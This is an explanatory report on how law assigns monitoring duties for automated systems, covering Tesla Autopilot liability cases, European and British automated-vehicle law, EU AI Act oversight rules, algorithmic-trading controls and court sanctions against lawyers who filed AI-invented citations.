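On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. She died and he was severely injured. Tesla said in a statement quoted by the public radio station WYSU (2025) that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which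 overrode the car's system.

McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family. The plaintiffs offered to settle with Tesla for $60 million, but Tesla refused, according to Fortune (2025). In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury put the harm at $129 million. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, with $19.5 million going to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

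Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

#### Whether a developer should answer for the driver

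The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could have designed Autopilot to keep drivers like McGee watching, or to stop them using it where it did not work well. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, their main theories of defect were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for, and did too little to ensure that they paid attention. The plaintiffs also objected to the name, which suggests that the car needs less supervision than it does.

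In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla's appeal argue that McGee caused the crash by overriding the car's safety features, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented it. The plaintiffs wanted three features: a restriction on where Autopilot worked, a camera watching the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The groups argue that ordinary buyers did not expect any of these in 2019, and that the third could make a car brake for hazards that weren't there and be hit from behind. They also say Tesla had no duty to warn people against driving while searching the floor for a phone.

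Since 2017 General Motors had sold a Cadillac whose hands-free system had a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped highways. Two of the three features were thus available, though rare, which weakens the argument from custom. Under Florida law, a design is judged by the knowledge of its time. Suppose better driver monitoring adds $50 to the cost of a car, and each serious crash does $10 million of harm. By Hand's formula, the monitoring is worthwhile if it prevents more than one such crash for every 200,000 cars.

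Causation is the harder question, because McGee's foot was on the accelerator and a car with no automation would also have run the stop sign. The plaintiffs had to convince the jury that Autopilot made McGee more willing to take his eyes off the road, or that a better design would have brought his attention back. The studies of Volvo and Tesla drivers make this plausible for drivers in general, but they can't show what McGee would have done. In other crashes the driver is plainly the cause. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a Tesla driver who hit a Texas house, killing a 76-year-old woman, had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

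The business groups' most important economic argument is that the verdict discourages developers from offering features that save lives, because Tesla might have avoided liability by leaving out driver assistance altogether. This argument has some force against the third feature, since a developer should not have to provide more emergency braking merely because its car also steers itself. It is weaker against the other two, which address a danger that Autopilot itself may create. Evidence from insurers suggests that if liability made partial automation more expensive or less common, drivers would mainly lose a convenience.

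#### What the damages do to incentives

The jury divided the compensatory damages by fault. As the warehouse example showed, splitting one loss between two parties can leave both with too little reason to prevent it. McGee's share was about $86 million, far more than most drivers could pay. Tesla's share covers only a third of the harm, so its incentive to prevent such harm depends heavily on what happens to the punitive damages.

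| Punitive damages | Tesla pays in total | Compared with the $129 million harm |
|---|---|---|
| None, as Tesla argues | $42.6 million | 33% |
| Equal to Tesla's compensatory share | $85.1 million | 66% |
| Three times that share | $170.3 million | 132% |
| The jury's award | $242.6 million | 188% |

The middle two rows use alternative limits that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce proposes, one from the federal constitution and one from a Florida statute. Tesla would bear the whole harm if the punitive damages were about $86 million. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that no punitive award is justified when the driver was mainly at fault. That may be right if the purpose is to punish, but a developer that is less to blame than the driver can still have the cheaper way to prevent future crashes.

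A developer that pays 188% of the harm in one case also does not necessarily pay too much overall, because developers pay nothing in many other cases. Most people killed in crashes involving Autopilot have been the drivers. Marquette Law School points out that in most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing. In the first trial over such a death, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Developers therefore have the strongest legal reason to keep drivers attentive when a bystander is likely to be hurt, even though their customers face more of the danger.

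The evidence may also favour whoever holds the data. At trial there were suggestions that Tesla had deleted records of the crash. After investigating the two Ford crashes, the NTSB asked regulators to require every new car with partial automation to record when the system was on and what alerts it gave.

### Settlements, and owners who rely on the car

Tesla settled at least two more such lawsuits in 2026. In 2023 Johna Story, aged 71, got out of her car on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sun. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving hit and killed her. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case ended on undisclosed terms, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports another settlement in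 September. Private settlements compensate families, but they leave other drivers and developers without a ruling on how much monitoring the law requires.

The Arizona crash also led the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, to investigate whether the system warns drivers when glare, dust or fog blinds its cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the problem until immediately before impact. NHTSA also found other crashes in which the driver got no alert, or got one too late to react. A driver should slow down in blinding sun even without an alert. But a driver who has seen the software handle everything else for months may not know that it can fail in glare, and only Tesla can see the pattern across its fleet.

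Some owners now leave nearly all their driving to the car. Rohullah Hashimi, an Uber driver in San Francisco, estimated in August 2026 that he relies on Tesla's system about 95% of the time. His Uber score for smooth driving, which covers braking and acceleration, rose from 70% to 98%. The score doesn't measure whether he would notice a child running into the road.

Other drivers may be unable to supervise well however hard they try. Tesla's instructions require an attentive driver, and the company has promoted its system to older people, including in a video of a 93-year-old woman driving to see her family. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Brian White, an injury lawyer, who says that people with slow reactions, poor sight or failing memory are "a poor backup for the software".

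Crash data offer only a hint about these drivers. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a study by carmakers and the American government, found that an unexpectedly large share of the cars that drivers aged 65 and over ran off the road had lane assistance. The study could not establish whether the assistance was switched on, and did not directly test whether it works. Without automation, a woman of 93 might drive the car herself, with the same slow reactions, or stay at home. Those are the right comparisons, rather than an attentive driver of 40. If she is safer supervising automation than driving unaided, a duty she can only partly fulfil may still be better than a ban. Nobody has published crash rates that would settle this.

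### Laws that move the responsibility

The driver of a moving Level 2 car is usually the only person who can see a hazard and act on it, but the developer decides how easily the driver can stop looking. Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024) reports that Tesla's two systems and nine others did poorly when IIHS rated the safeguards of partial automation systems in 2024. Yet at least one system did well in each category, and IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* suggests that a simple software update might fix some of the faults. The developer is therefore probably the cheapest cost avoider for driver inattention.

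Design can help keep drivers engaged without a camera. Some cars let the driver adjust the steering without switching the system off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey in which drivers of these cars were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. People may not do what they say in a survey, but the idea is cheap to test.

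#### UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171, which applies in Europe and many other countries but not the United States, roughly divides the duty between the driver and the developer. The driver must still supervise, and the developer must build a car that checks whether the driver is doing so, gives stronger and stronger warnings if not, and stops itself if the driver doesn't respond. A developer cannot get approval to sell a system that lacks these checks.

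The rule works only as well as the test of the driver's attention, and outsiders may be unable to judge that test. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the Netherlands approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under the regulation in April 2026 but sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. Stopping the car can also be dangerous. Popa describes two American crashes in October 2025 in which a Tesla with driver assistance engaged stood still in a live motorway lane. Other vehicles hit both cars, and both drivers died. Tesla's public reports conceal why the cars had stopped, so outsiders cannot tell whether an unresponsive driver was a factor.

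#### The German Road Traffic Act

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow conditional automation. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over at once when the system signals or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer drive safely. The system must signal early enough for the driver to take over. This duty is much lighter than constant watching, but the requirement to notice obvious circumstances is vague. A driver who is allowed to read email may reasonably miss something that looks obvious to a court afterwards.

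An injured person still claims first against the car's keeper, usually its owner, who is strictly liable up to a cap. Parliament doubled the cap for harm caused by automated driving, to €10 million for deaths and injuries. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. Neither can improve the software, so this part of the law compensates victims well but makes the wrong party pay first. The developer pays only if the keeper's insurer can prove a defect and recover the money. The Act does help with evidence by requiring the car to record when control passed between the person and the system.

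#### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by allowing the government to authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs a supervising driver therefore cannot qualify. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

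While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. They lose this immunity if they fail to take over within a set period after the car prompts them to, and it never covers matters such as insurance or wearing a seat belt. A company, usually the developer, is responsible to the regulator for how the car drives and faces fines if it falls short. These duties suit each party, because only the company can correct the software and the user can easily stay sober and awake.

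The immunity covers criminal offences, not compensation. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer pays the injured person first and can then claim from whoever was responsible, including the developer. The insurer can limit what it pays an owner who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update, which gives the owner a reason to install it. The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to market a car that isn't authorised as self-driving in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. This addresses the plaintiffs' complaint about the name Autopilot, and it applies even if no one has crashed.

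#### When nobody in the car is watching

Both countries also provide for vehicles with no user to take over. Britain requires a licensed operator to oversee each journey. Germany, under amendments from 2021, requires a "technical supervisor", who can shut the vehicle down or approve a manoeuvre remotely but need not watch it constantly. Neither law requires passengers to monitor the vehicle. The company running the service must arrange the oversight, and can spread the cost of a control room and trained staff over many vehicles.

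## Monitoring duties that regulation places on organisations

Organisations in many other fields will soon monitor autonomous systems, as companies do when they oversee driverless vehicles from a control room. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, to monitor them. The Act regulates both developers, which it calls providers, and users, which it calls deployers. A user that breaches its monitoring duties can face a fine even if nobody has been hurt.

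No user has had to comply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley says the delay happened because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Nobody can therefore measure what the duties achieve, and for now we can judge them only by examining their design and comparing them with older rules.

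### What the user must do

Article 26, as published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets out the user's duties. A company that uses software to rank job applicants, for example, must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the software "on the basis of the instructions for use". It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, so they may no longer exist if an applicant sues a year later.

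If the company has reason to think the software may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, the company must stop using the software and tell the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. If the company identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the developer, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

Article 26 does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch. It also makes finding faults expensive, because some faults require the company to suspend the system. Suppose a check costs 5, one check in 1,000 reveals such a fault, and suspension costs the company 5,000 in lost work. Suspension then adds 5 to the average cost of a check, which doubles it. Suspension may still be right for society, but it mostly benefits applicants and other companies that use the same software. A company that expects this has a reason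 to check less thoroughly.

### What the developer must build

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems that people can effectively oversee, because even a competent overseer can do little with a system that hides its errors. The developer must build some safeguards into the system and identify others for the user to carry out. Overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system safely. These abilities roughly match the conditions for worthwhile monitoring, which are that the user can see an error, understand it and act in time.

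Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), illustrates the article with an insulin pump. A physical fault causes a wrong blood reading, the software proposes the wrong dose, and the patient injects it because no doctor reviewed it. Assigning a doctor to review doses would help only if the developer had designed the system to show the doctor the reading as well as the dose.

Article 14 sets its most exact rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4% of false matches. But if both trust the machine in the same cases, the figure stays close to 20%, and the second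 person adds cost without much safety. Two reviewers also reject more true matches. If each wrongly rejects 5%, again independently, the pair will reject almost 10%.

#### Automation bias in the Act

Article 14 requires the developer to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act concentrates on developers and does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. The user controls many of those conditions. For example, a recruiter whose employer requires her to clear 200 applications a day will probably accept most of the software's rankings, even if the developer has clearly warned her against relying on them too much.

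Laux and Ruschemeier also ask whether the law should require awareness of automation bias or regulate the bias itself. A requirement to be aware is hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to establish what an overseer was thinking. It may also do little good, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions did not prevent automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI. A standard could then require the developer to test whether typical overseers catch planted errors, which is easier to verify than awareness. AESIA's non-binding guide already lists forced errors among ways to keep overseers aware.

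The 2026 amendments weakened a related duty on staff training. Developers and users previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Article 26 still requires the overseers of high-risk systems to be competent, so the change matters more for other people who handle the output.

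### How the user's findings should reach the developer

Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, including data that users provide. Article 26 requires users to inform the developer "where relevant". If the data show that the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, the developer must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The Act thus links the user's monitoring to the developer's maintenance, whereas most liability rules leave the parties to arrange that link themselves.

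Reporting faults to the developer is valuable because one user rarely sees enough of them to recognise a pattern. Suppose 500 companies each use the same software for 2,000 tasks a year, and a fault affects one task in 10,000. Each company will encounter the fault about once in five years on average, but together they will encounter it about 100 times a year. If overseers notice half of these cases and report a fifth of those they notice, the developer receives ten reports a year, which is probably enough to find the cause. If they report only one in 50 of those they notice, the developer receives one report a year and may dismiss it as an accident.

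A report may reveal that the user's own staff were slow to react, and the words "where relevant" leave the user considerable discretion. The duty to report serious incidents is much firmer, but it applies only after someone has suffered harm that earlier reports might have prevented. A developer could make reporting easier with a button on the overseer's screen, or collect the data automatically if the user and data protection law allow it.

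The Commission originally had the power to impose a standard plan for collecting these data. The amendments replaced this power with a requirement to publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Developers of stand-alone systems will then have three months before their duties begin. The template could be most useful if it included a question about how developers will obtain reports of ordinary errors from users.

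### Systems outside the duties

Many systems will stay outside these rules after 2027. If a developer lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date, neither the developer nor the system's users need to comply unless the design changes significantly. The developer can keep selling new copies of the same model. However, older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

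This exemption gives developers a reason to avoid major improvements. Suppose a redesign would prevent 50,000 of harm a year but cost 30,000 a year, plus 40,000 in annual compliance costs for the developer and its customers. The developer and customers would be better off keeping the old design even if they bore all the harm themselves. The new duties might produce benefits that justify their cost, but those benefits would go partly to other people. Small security patches should not count as significant changes in design, so the problem mainly concerns larger redesigns.

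The European Union also removed machinery from most of the Act. The Commission must write AI requirements into the separate rules for machines by 2 August 2028. The provisions it must reflect there include Article 14 on oversight and Article 72 on collecting data, but not Article 26. A warehouse robot's developer will therefore have to make it possible to oversee the robot, but the warehouse company will have no duty under Article 26 to oversee it. General workplace safety law and national negligence law still apply to the company. Cars were already outside most of the Act.

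### Whether instructions can shift the risk

Users must monitor on the basis of the developer's instructions, so the developer helps decide how much monitoring the law requires. It may have an interest in requiring too much. In the earlier example, where each hourly check cost 2, six checks were efficient. Suppose that courts treat the instructions as the standard of care, that a user who falls short pays for all the harm, and that the developer pays if the user complied.

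| Checks the instructions demand | What the user does | User's hourly cost | Developer's expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Makes 6 | 12 | 14.3 |
| 10 | Makes 10 | 20 | 9.1 |
| 13 | Makes 13 | 26 | 7.1 |
| 14 | Makes 6, in breach | 26.3 | 0 |

The developer gains most by writing instructions so demanding that users ignore them. The user still makes six checks, but the developer no longer pays for accidents and so loses its reason to maintain the system. If courts held a careless user liable only for the harm that the missing checks would have prevented, the developer would still pay 6.7 an hour in the last case, so it would gain less from writing such instructions.

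A buyer who understood the last row would pay 14.3 less for each hour of use than under the first row, which would cancel the developer's gain. Large companies with lawyers may well read the instructions this closely before buying, but a small employer with a monthly subscription probably will not. A developer may also make the opposite mistake and ask for too little monitoring, because software that needs constant attention is harder to sell.

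The Act limits excessive instructions to some extent. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and any left to the user must be appropriate for them to carry out. Article 26 also leaves users free to organise their own staff. An instruction to verify 5,000 rankings a day by hand would be hard to defend under these rules. But the developers of most stand-alone systems assess their own compliance, so an outsider may read the instructions critically only after something has gone wrong.

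Guidance from the Commission could set limits in advance. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces the Commission's plans for 2026, which included guidelines on the obligations of developers and users. The draft the Commission published in May covers only which systems count as high-risk, and the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that guidelines on obligations will come later. The amended Act requires guidelines on Article 26.

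In November 2026 the European Commission published a draft template for some users of high-risk systems, described in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The template helps them assess how a system may affect people's rights before they start using it. They must also update the assessment when circumstances change. Doing the assessment may lead an organisation to think about oversight before it buys a system, when it can still choose one that is easier to monitor. The template does not specify how often overseers should check the system.

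### What the penalties deter

Fines under these parts of the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's global annual turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The limit is whichever amount is higher for large companies, and whichever is lower for small firms. The 2026 amendments extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized. For such a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine fell from €15 million to €3 million.

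A fine deters a breach if its size multiplied by the chance of receiving it exceeds what the company saves by breaching. If proper monitoring costs €200,000 a year and the maximum fine is €15 million, a company that cares only about money will comply if it expects regulators to catch it in more than about 1.3% of years. With a maximum of €3 million, the threshold is 6.7%. Regulators will rarely impose the maximum. If they usually impose a tenth of it, the thresholds rise to 13% and 67%, and the second is far higher than any regulator is likely to achieve.

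Inspectors can detect missing logs or overseers far more easily than inattention. Fines are therefore likely to be better at making organisations appoint overseers and keep training records and logs than at making them monitor carefully. The appointments and records are still useful if they help injured people prove negligence, so the Act's effect will depend partly on liability law.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

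The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022 would have linked monitoring duties to liability by helping people who sued the user of a high-risk system for negligence. A claimant could have established fault by showing that the user had failed to monitor the system according to its instructions, or to suspend it when necessary. If the fault had probably influenced the system's output, and the output had caused the harm, the court would have presumed that the fault caused the output unless the user proved otherwise. Courts could also have ordered developers and users to disclose evidence.

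This presumption would have addressed a gap in ordinary negligence, under which the warehouse user can make three checks an hour instead of six and never owe damages, because no victim can show that the missing checks would probably have prevented the accident. If the user had to pay for every accident unless they could disprove causation, they would make all six checks, because six would cost 12 while three would cost 31 (6 for the checks and 25 in expected damages).

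A user with good statistics could still have avoided liability by proving that 57% of the accidents would have happened anyway. The presumption would thus have mattered most where nobody had such figures, which is common with new systems. It might also have been hard to apply to missed errors, since a person who fails to watch a system does not usually influence its output. A court would have had to reason that suspending the system in time would have prevented the output.

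The proposal also left out many advisory systems. Its recitals excluded cases where a person considered the system's advice and then caused the harm by their own decision. A recruiter who followed a bad ranking might therefore have faced the same rules of proof as before.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal, and later withdrew it. National law now determines whether a breach of Article 26 counts as negligence and who must prove causation. The new Product Liability Directive eases the burden of proof only in claims over defective products, which are mostly brought against developers. An injured person may therefore find it easier to sue the developer even when the user's inattention was the main problem.

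### A more exact duty in financial trading

Financial institutions can satisfy the monitoring duty in Article 26 by following the governance rules in financial services law. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has imposed a more exact duty on banks and brokers that trade by algorithm since January 2018. A firm must monitor its algorithms in real time for signs of disorderly trading while they are sending orders. Both the trader in charge and a risk-control function that does not answer to that trader must do this monitoring. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, and the firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately.

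Unlike Article 26, this regulation specifies who must monitor, when, and how quickly an alert must follow. Speed matters because trading losses can grow very fast. In August 2012, before these rules existed, a faulty program at the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, or roughly $170,000 a second. At that rate, a firm that received an alert after five seconds and stopped trading at once would have lost less than $1 million. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

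Nobody seems to have measured how many trading-algorithm accidents the European rules prevent. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, reviewed the regime in 2021 and concluded that it had broadly met its objectives, but ESMA relied largely on the views of firms and supervisors. It could not compare similar markets with and without the rules. Firms also lose their own money when their algorithms fail, so many would monitor them even without the rules.

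A British case shows that exact rules can still fail. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion and passed the rest to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had dismissed a pop-up listing 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. British regulators, who had kept the EU's rules after Brexit, fined the firm £61.6 million in 2024. They found its real-time monitoring ineffective because staff took too long to escalate the alerts.

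The controls that blocked $255 billion did far more to limit the error than the people watching. The Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two regulators, criticised the firm for having no automatic block that would have rejected the whole order. For errors that a machine can recognise, such as an order thousands of times too large, a rule requiring an automatic block is likely to be more effective than one requiring a person to watch.

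Exact monitoring rules also suit trading better than hiring. An unusual burst of orders shows up within seconds, and a firm can usually cancel the remaining ones cheaply. Bias in a hiring tool may appear only after thousands of decisions, so a five-second alert would be useless. A similar rule for hiring might require the company to compare the tool's results across groups of applicants every month and investigate differences above a stated size.

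### State laws in the United States

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American law on users of high-risk AI. It would have required them to run a risk-management programme and assess their systems every year. The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The replacement applies from 1 January 2027, the same day as new Californian rules on automated decisions.

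Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes Colorado's law, which covers tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and insurance. A user must tell people that it uses such a tool. If a decision goes against someone, the user must explain the tool's role and how to correct wrong personal data. These duties mostly inform the people affected, who may then find errors that the user missed.

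Colorado's draft rules also cover "meaningful human review", which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce counts among the obligations with the greatest impact. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on the Chamber's behalf for at least a year between the final rules and the start of the obligations. Consumer groups including EPIC have asked for stronger rules. The state's attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding. The promise also does little to deter inattention, since a company whose reviewers approve everything out of habit has probably not broken the law intentionally.

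California's rules apply only where a tool makes a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, review it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A company can therefore avoid the rules by appointing a reviewer who meets these conditions, much as a user can gain protection under a safe harbour by monitoring. None of the conditions concerns how many errors the reviewer catches. Colorado's rules, by contrast, cover a tool that materially influences a decision even if a person makes the decision.

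With some exceptions, companies covered by the Californian rules must let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. Appeals direct reviewers to cases where errors are more likely. Suppose a tool rejects 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly, and 60 applicants appeal, including 20 of those 50. The reviewer then finds an error in one case in three, compared with one in 20 if the company reviewed every rejection. But the reviewer doesn't see the other 30 wrongful rejections or any wrongful acceptances, because nobody appeals them.

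New York City's law on automated hiring tools gives some idea of how companies respond when they can judge for themselves whether a duty applies. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. It requires employers to publish a yearly bias audit of tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law, and a regulator looking at the same websites could not have told either.

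## Professionals who must check AI output, and users of AI agents

Unlike New York's employers, who can judge for themselves whether the city's law on hiring tools applies to them, lawyers who sign a court filing must make sure that the cases it cites exist and support the argument. This duty is much older than AI. A duty to check AI output should be at least as likely to work here as anywhere else, because looking up a case takes a few minutes, the lawyer can do it before anyone relies on the filing, and courts punish lawyers who don't.

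### Lawyers and invented cases

The best-known breach came in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a federal court in New York. The claimant's lawyers had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT, and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline questioned these, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000, and to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who maintains the database *AI Hallucination Cases*, notes that the judge punished the lawyers for defending the false citations as well as for the original error.

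Checking that a case exists is easily worth its cost. Suppose that looking up one citation takes $10 of a lawyer's time, and that an invented case costs the court and the other side $1,000. The check is worthwhile if more than 1% of citations are invented. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations* tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 drafting prompts and verified more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57% of its citations, so each check would have prevented about $66 of harm on average. An automatic lookup costing ten cents would be worthwhile even if only one citation in 5,000 were invented.

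*Is this Citation on Point* notes that database lookups catch most invented cases, but someone has to read a real case to check that it supports the argument. Users of specialist tools also need to check the output. In tests by Magesh and colleagues (2025), reported in *Hallucination-Free*, research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, though the companies may have improved them since.

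Knowing about the problem does not guarantee a proper check either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and attributed nonexistent quotations to real cases in a filing. After someone pointed this out, he removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself but did not penalize the firm, because it had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

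#### How many breaches courts have found

Charlotin counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. His total rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025), and had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

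The quarterly figures for 2026 have started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had found only 117 decisions for the fourth quarter by late November, but that figure will rise, because the quarter had more than a month left and he finds some decisions after the quarter they date from. He had added 150 decisions since 10 October, and with only 117 in the fourth quarter, at least 33 must be from earlier quarters. Recent quarters therefore look better at first than they do later.

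People without a lawyer account for most of the American entries. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted 885 entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Sanctions did not stop the problem from growing. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson reached the same conclusion in *Who Checks the Citations* (May 2026) after finding more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations.

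#### What a breach costs the lawyer

Courts respond inconsistently when lawyers fail to check AI output. A federal judge barred one lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to take care, but a dissenting judge counted "an astonishing number" of errors and wanted a sanction.

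Fines alone give lawyers little reason to check. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 158 included a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. If a lawyer files a brief with 20 unchecked citations, each with a 6.57% chance of being invented, the brief has about a three in four chance of containing at least one invented case. If courts notice 15% of briefs with invented cases, the lawyer can expect to pay about $90 per brief, while checking all 20 citations would cost $200. A few very large awards, such as one of $110,204, raise the average, but the main deterrents are probably professional. About a fifth of the lawyers' entries record a professional sanction, and an order naming the lawyer may also drive clients away.

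Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had been honest. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less had she been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and said something similar. Leniency encourages lawyers to withdraw an invented case quickly, before a judge relies on it. But it also weakens the incentive to check citations before filing, since a lawyer can plan to apologise if anyone notices.

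#### Why the count cannot show whether the duty works

The number of recorded cases depends on four things: how many filings people prepare with AI (N), the share that contain an invented case before anyone checks (e), the share of those that checking catches (v), and the share of the rest that a court notices and discusses (s). The count is

C = N × e × (1 − v) × s.

Only v measures how well people check, and it can't be determined from the number of database entries alone. Suppose there are a million AI-assisted filings, 5% contain an invented case, and lawyers catch 95% of the bad ones. Then 2,500 bad filings reach the courts, and if judges notice 15% of them, the database gains 375 entries, about as many as in the third quarter of 2026. If there are only 100,000 AI-assisted filings and lawyers catch half of the bad ones, with the other rates unchanged, the database still gains 375 entries.

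*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI-assisted filings are also increasing while recorded cases fall, the rate of recorded failures is falling faster than the count. But Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. If he is right, e has fallen because of the developers' work, and the decline is weak evidence that lawyers are checking more carefully.

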